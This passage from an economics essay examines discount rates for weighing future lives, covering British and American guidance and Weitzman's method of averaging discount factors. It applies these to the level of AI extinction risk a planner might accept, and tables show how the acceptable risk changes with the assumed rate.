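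| Total | 3.5% | 3%, after rounding |

The adjustment for rare disasters lowers the discount rate because survivors of an economic collapse would be poor and would value extra money highly. Extinction risk raises the rate because nobody would be left to benefit.

Freeman, Groom and their coauthors kept the British ρ at 0.5 percent based on expert opinion and what they considered the best available evidence, but noted that good estimates of social preferences are scarce. Freeman and Groom also helped write both expert surveys, so the British figure is not independent support for the economists' median.

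Britain currently also tests very long-term projects with ρ set to zero. Freeman and Groom would drop this test so that each project has a single present value. They would instead publish the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. For benefits more than 125 years away, and for very large projects that could transform the economy, they recommend a full analysis of people's wellbeing instead of a standard discount rate. Deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction from AI seems to need the same kind of analysis.

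American guidance does not give a separate figure for ρ. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analyzing regulations, sets discount rates of 3 and 7 percent for agencies to use. The 3 percent rate is based on returns on government bonds, and the 7 percent rate on pre-tax returns on private capital. Agencies may also test a lower positive rate when a rule affects later generations. A 2023 revision replaced the two standard rates with 2 percent, but an executive order in January 2025 directed the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version.

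Nesje and colleagues report that raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cut the first Trump administration's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide by a factor of seven. But these rates apply to money and already account for economic growth, so they can't be used as ρ in a growth-versus-extinction model.

### If the disagreement persists

Planners who can't settle on one rate could average either the rates or the discount factors, which are the weights that different rates give to a future year, but the two methods give different results. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the discount factors. He was writing about uncertain interest rates, but a planner could do the same with ρ.

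Suppose a planner thinks that 0.1 percent and 3 percent are equally likely to be the right value of ρ. For each future year, the planner averages the weights given by the two rates. The last column of the table shows how fast this average weight is falling at each date.

| Years from now | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 3% | Average weight | Yearly rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.55% |
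| 50 | 95% | 22% | 59% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 48% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 82% | 0.2% | 41% | 0.11% |
| 500 | 61% | almost 0% | 30% | 0.10% |

A planner who gives equal weight to the 0.1 percent and 3 percent views, and averages the weights they place on future lives, starts with a discount rate of 1.55 percent. That rate falls close to 0.1 percent within a century or two, because by then the 3 percent view gives the future almost no weight and nearly all of the average comes from the 0.1 percent view. Under this method, a life 200 years from now counts 41 percent as much as a life today. It would count only 4.5 percent as much if the planner averaged the rates instead and discounted at 1.55 percent throughout.

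Averaging the discount factors makes the planner much more cautious about AI. In the singularity case with γ = 2, v = 6 and ordinary growth of 2 percent, the acceptable extinction risk is 8.6 percent at ρ = 3 percent and 0.7 percent at ρ = 0.1 percent. With averaged discount factors, it is 0.9 percent. Even a planner who gave the lower rate only a 10 percent chance of being right would accept a risk of no more than 2.5 percent.

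The main objection is that disagreement about ethics differs from uncertainty about interest rates. People will eventually learn what return money invested today earned, but no future event will reveal the correct ρ. A planner can still give each moral view some chance of being right, but has to put the values they imply on a common scale before combining them. Weitzman's method gives a life today the same value under the patient and impatient views, so the future as a whole is worth far more under the patient one.

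The patient view no longer dominates if the planner scales the two views so that a life 200 years from now has the same value under both. A life today is then worth about 200 of those later lives on average, compared with 2.4 under Weitzman's method. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier raised a similar problem for uncertain interest rates, showing that the highest rate dominates if planners compare values at a future date instead of today.

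A planner could also give each view the same total weight across all time. The table compares this approach with Weitzman's method in the singularity case.

| Chance that 0.1% is right (otherwise 3%) | δ* if both views value a life today equally | δ* if both views have equal total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Giving a life today the same value under every ρ seems more natural, since people who disagree about ρ usually agree about that value. But this is a further ethical assumption, and someone who favors a high ρ could reasonably reject it because it makes the decision depend mostly on a low ρ that they consider unlikely.

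Like other discount rates that fall over time, the averaged rate makes plans hard to keep. Today's planner wants people a century from now to discount at about 0.25 percent a year. If those people still gave both views equal odds, they would start again at 1.55 percent and might accept a risk that today's planner wanted them to refuse.
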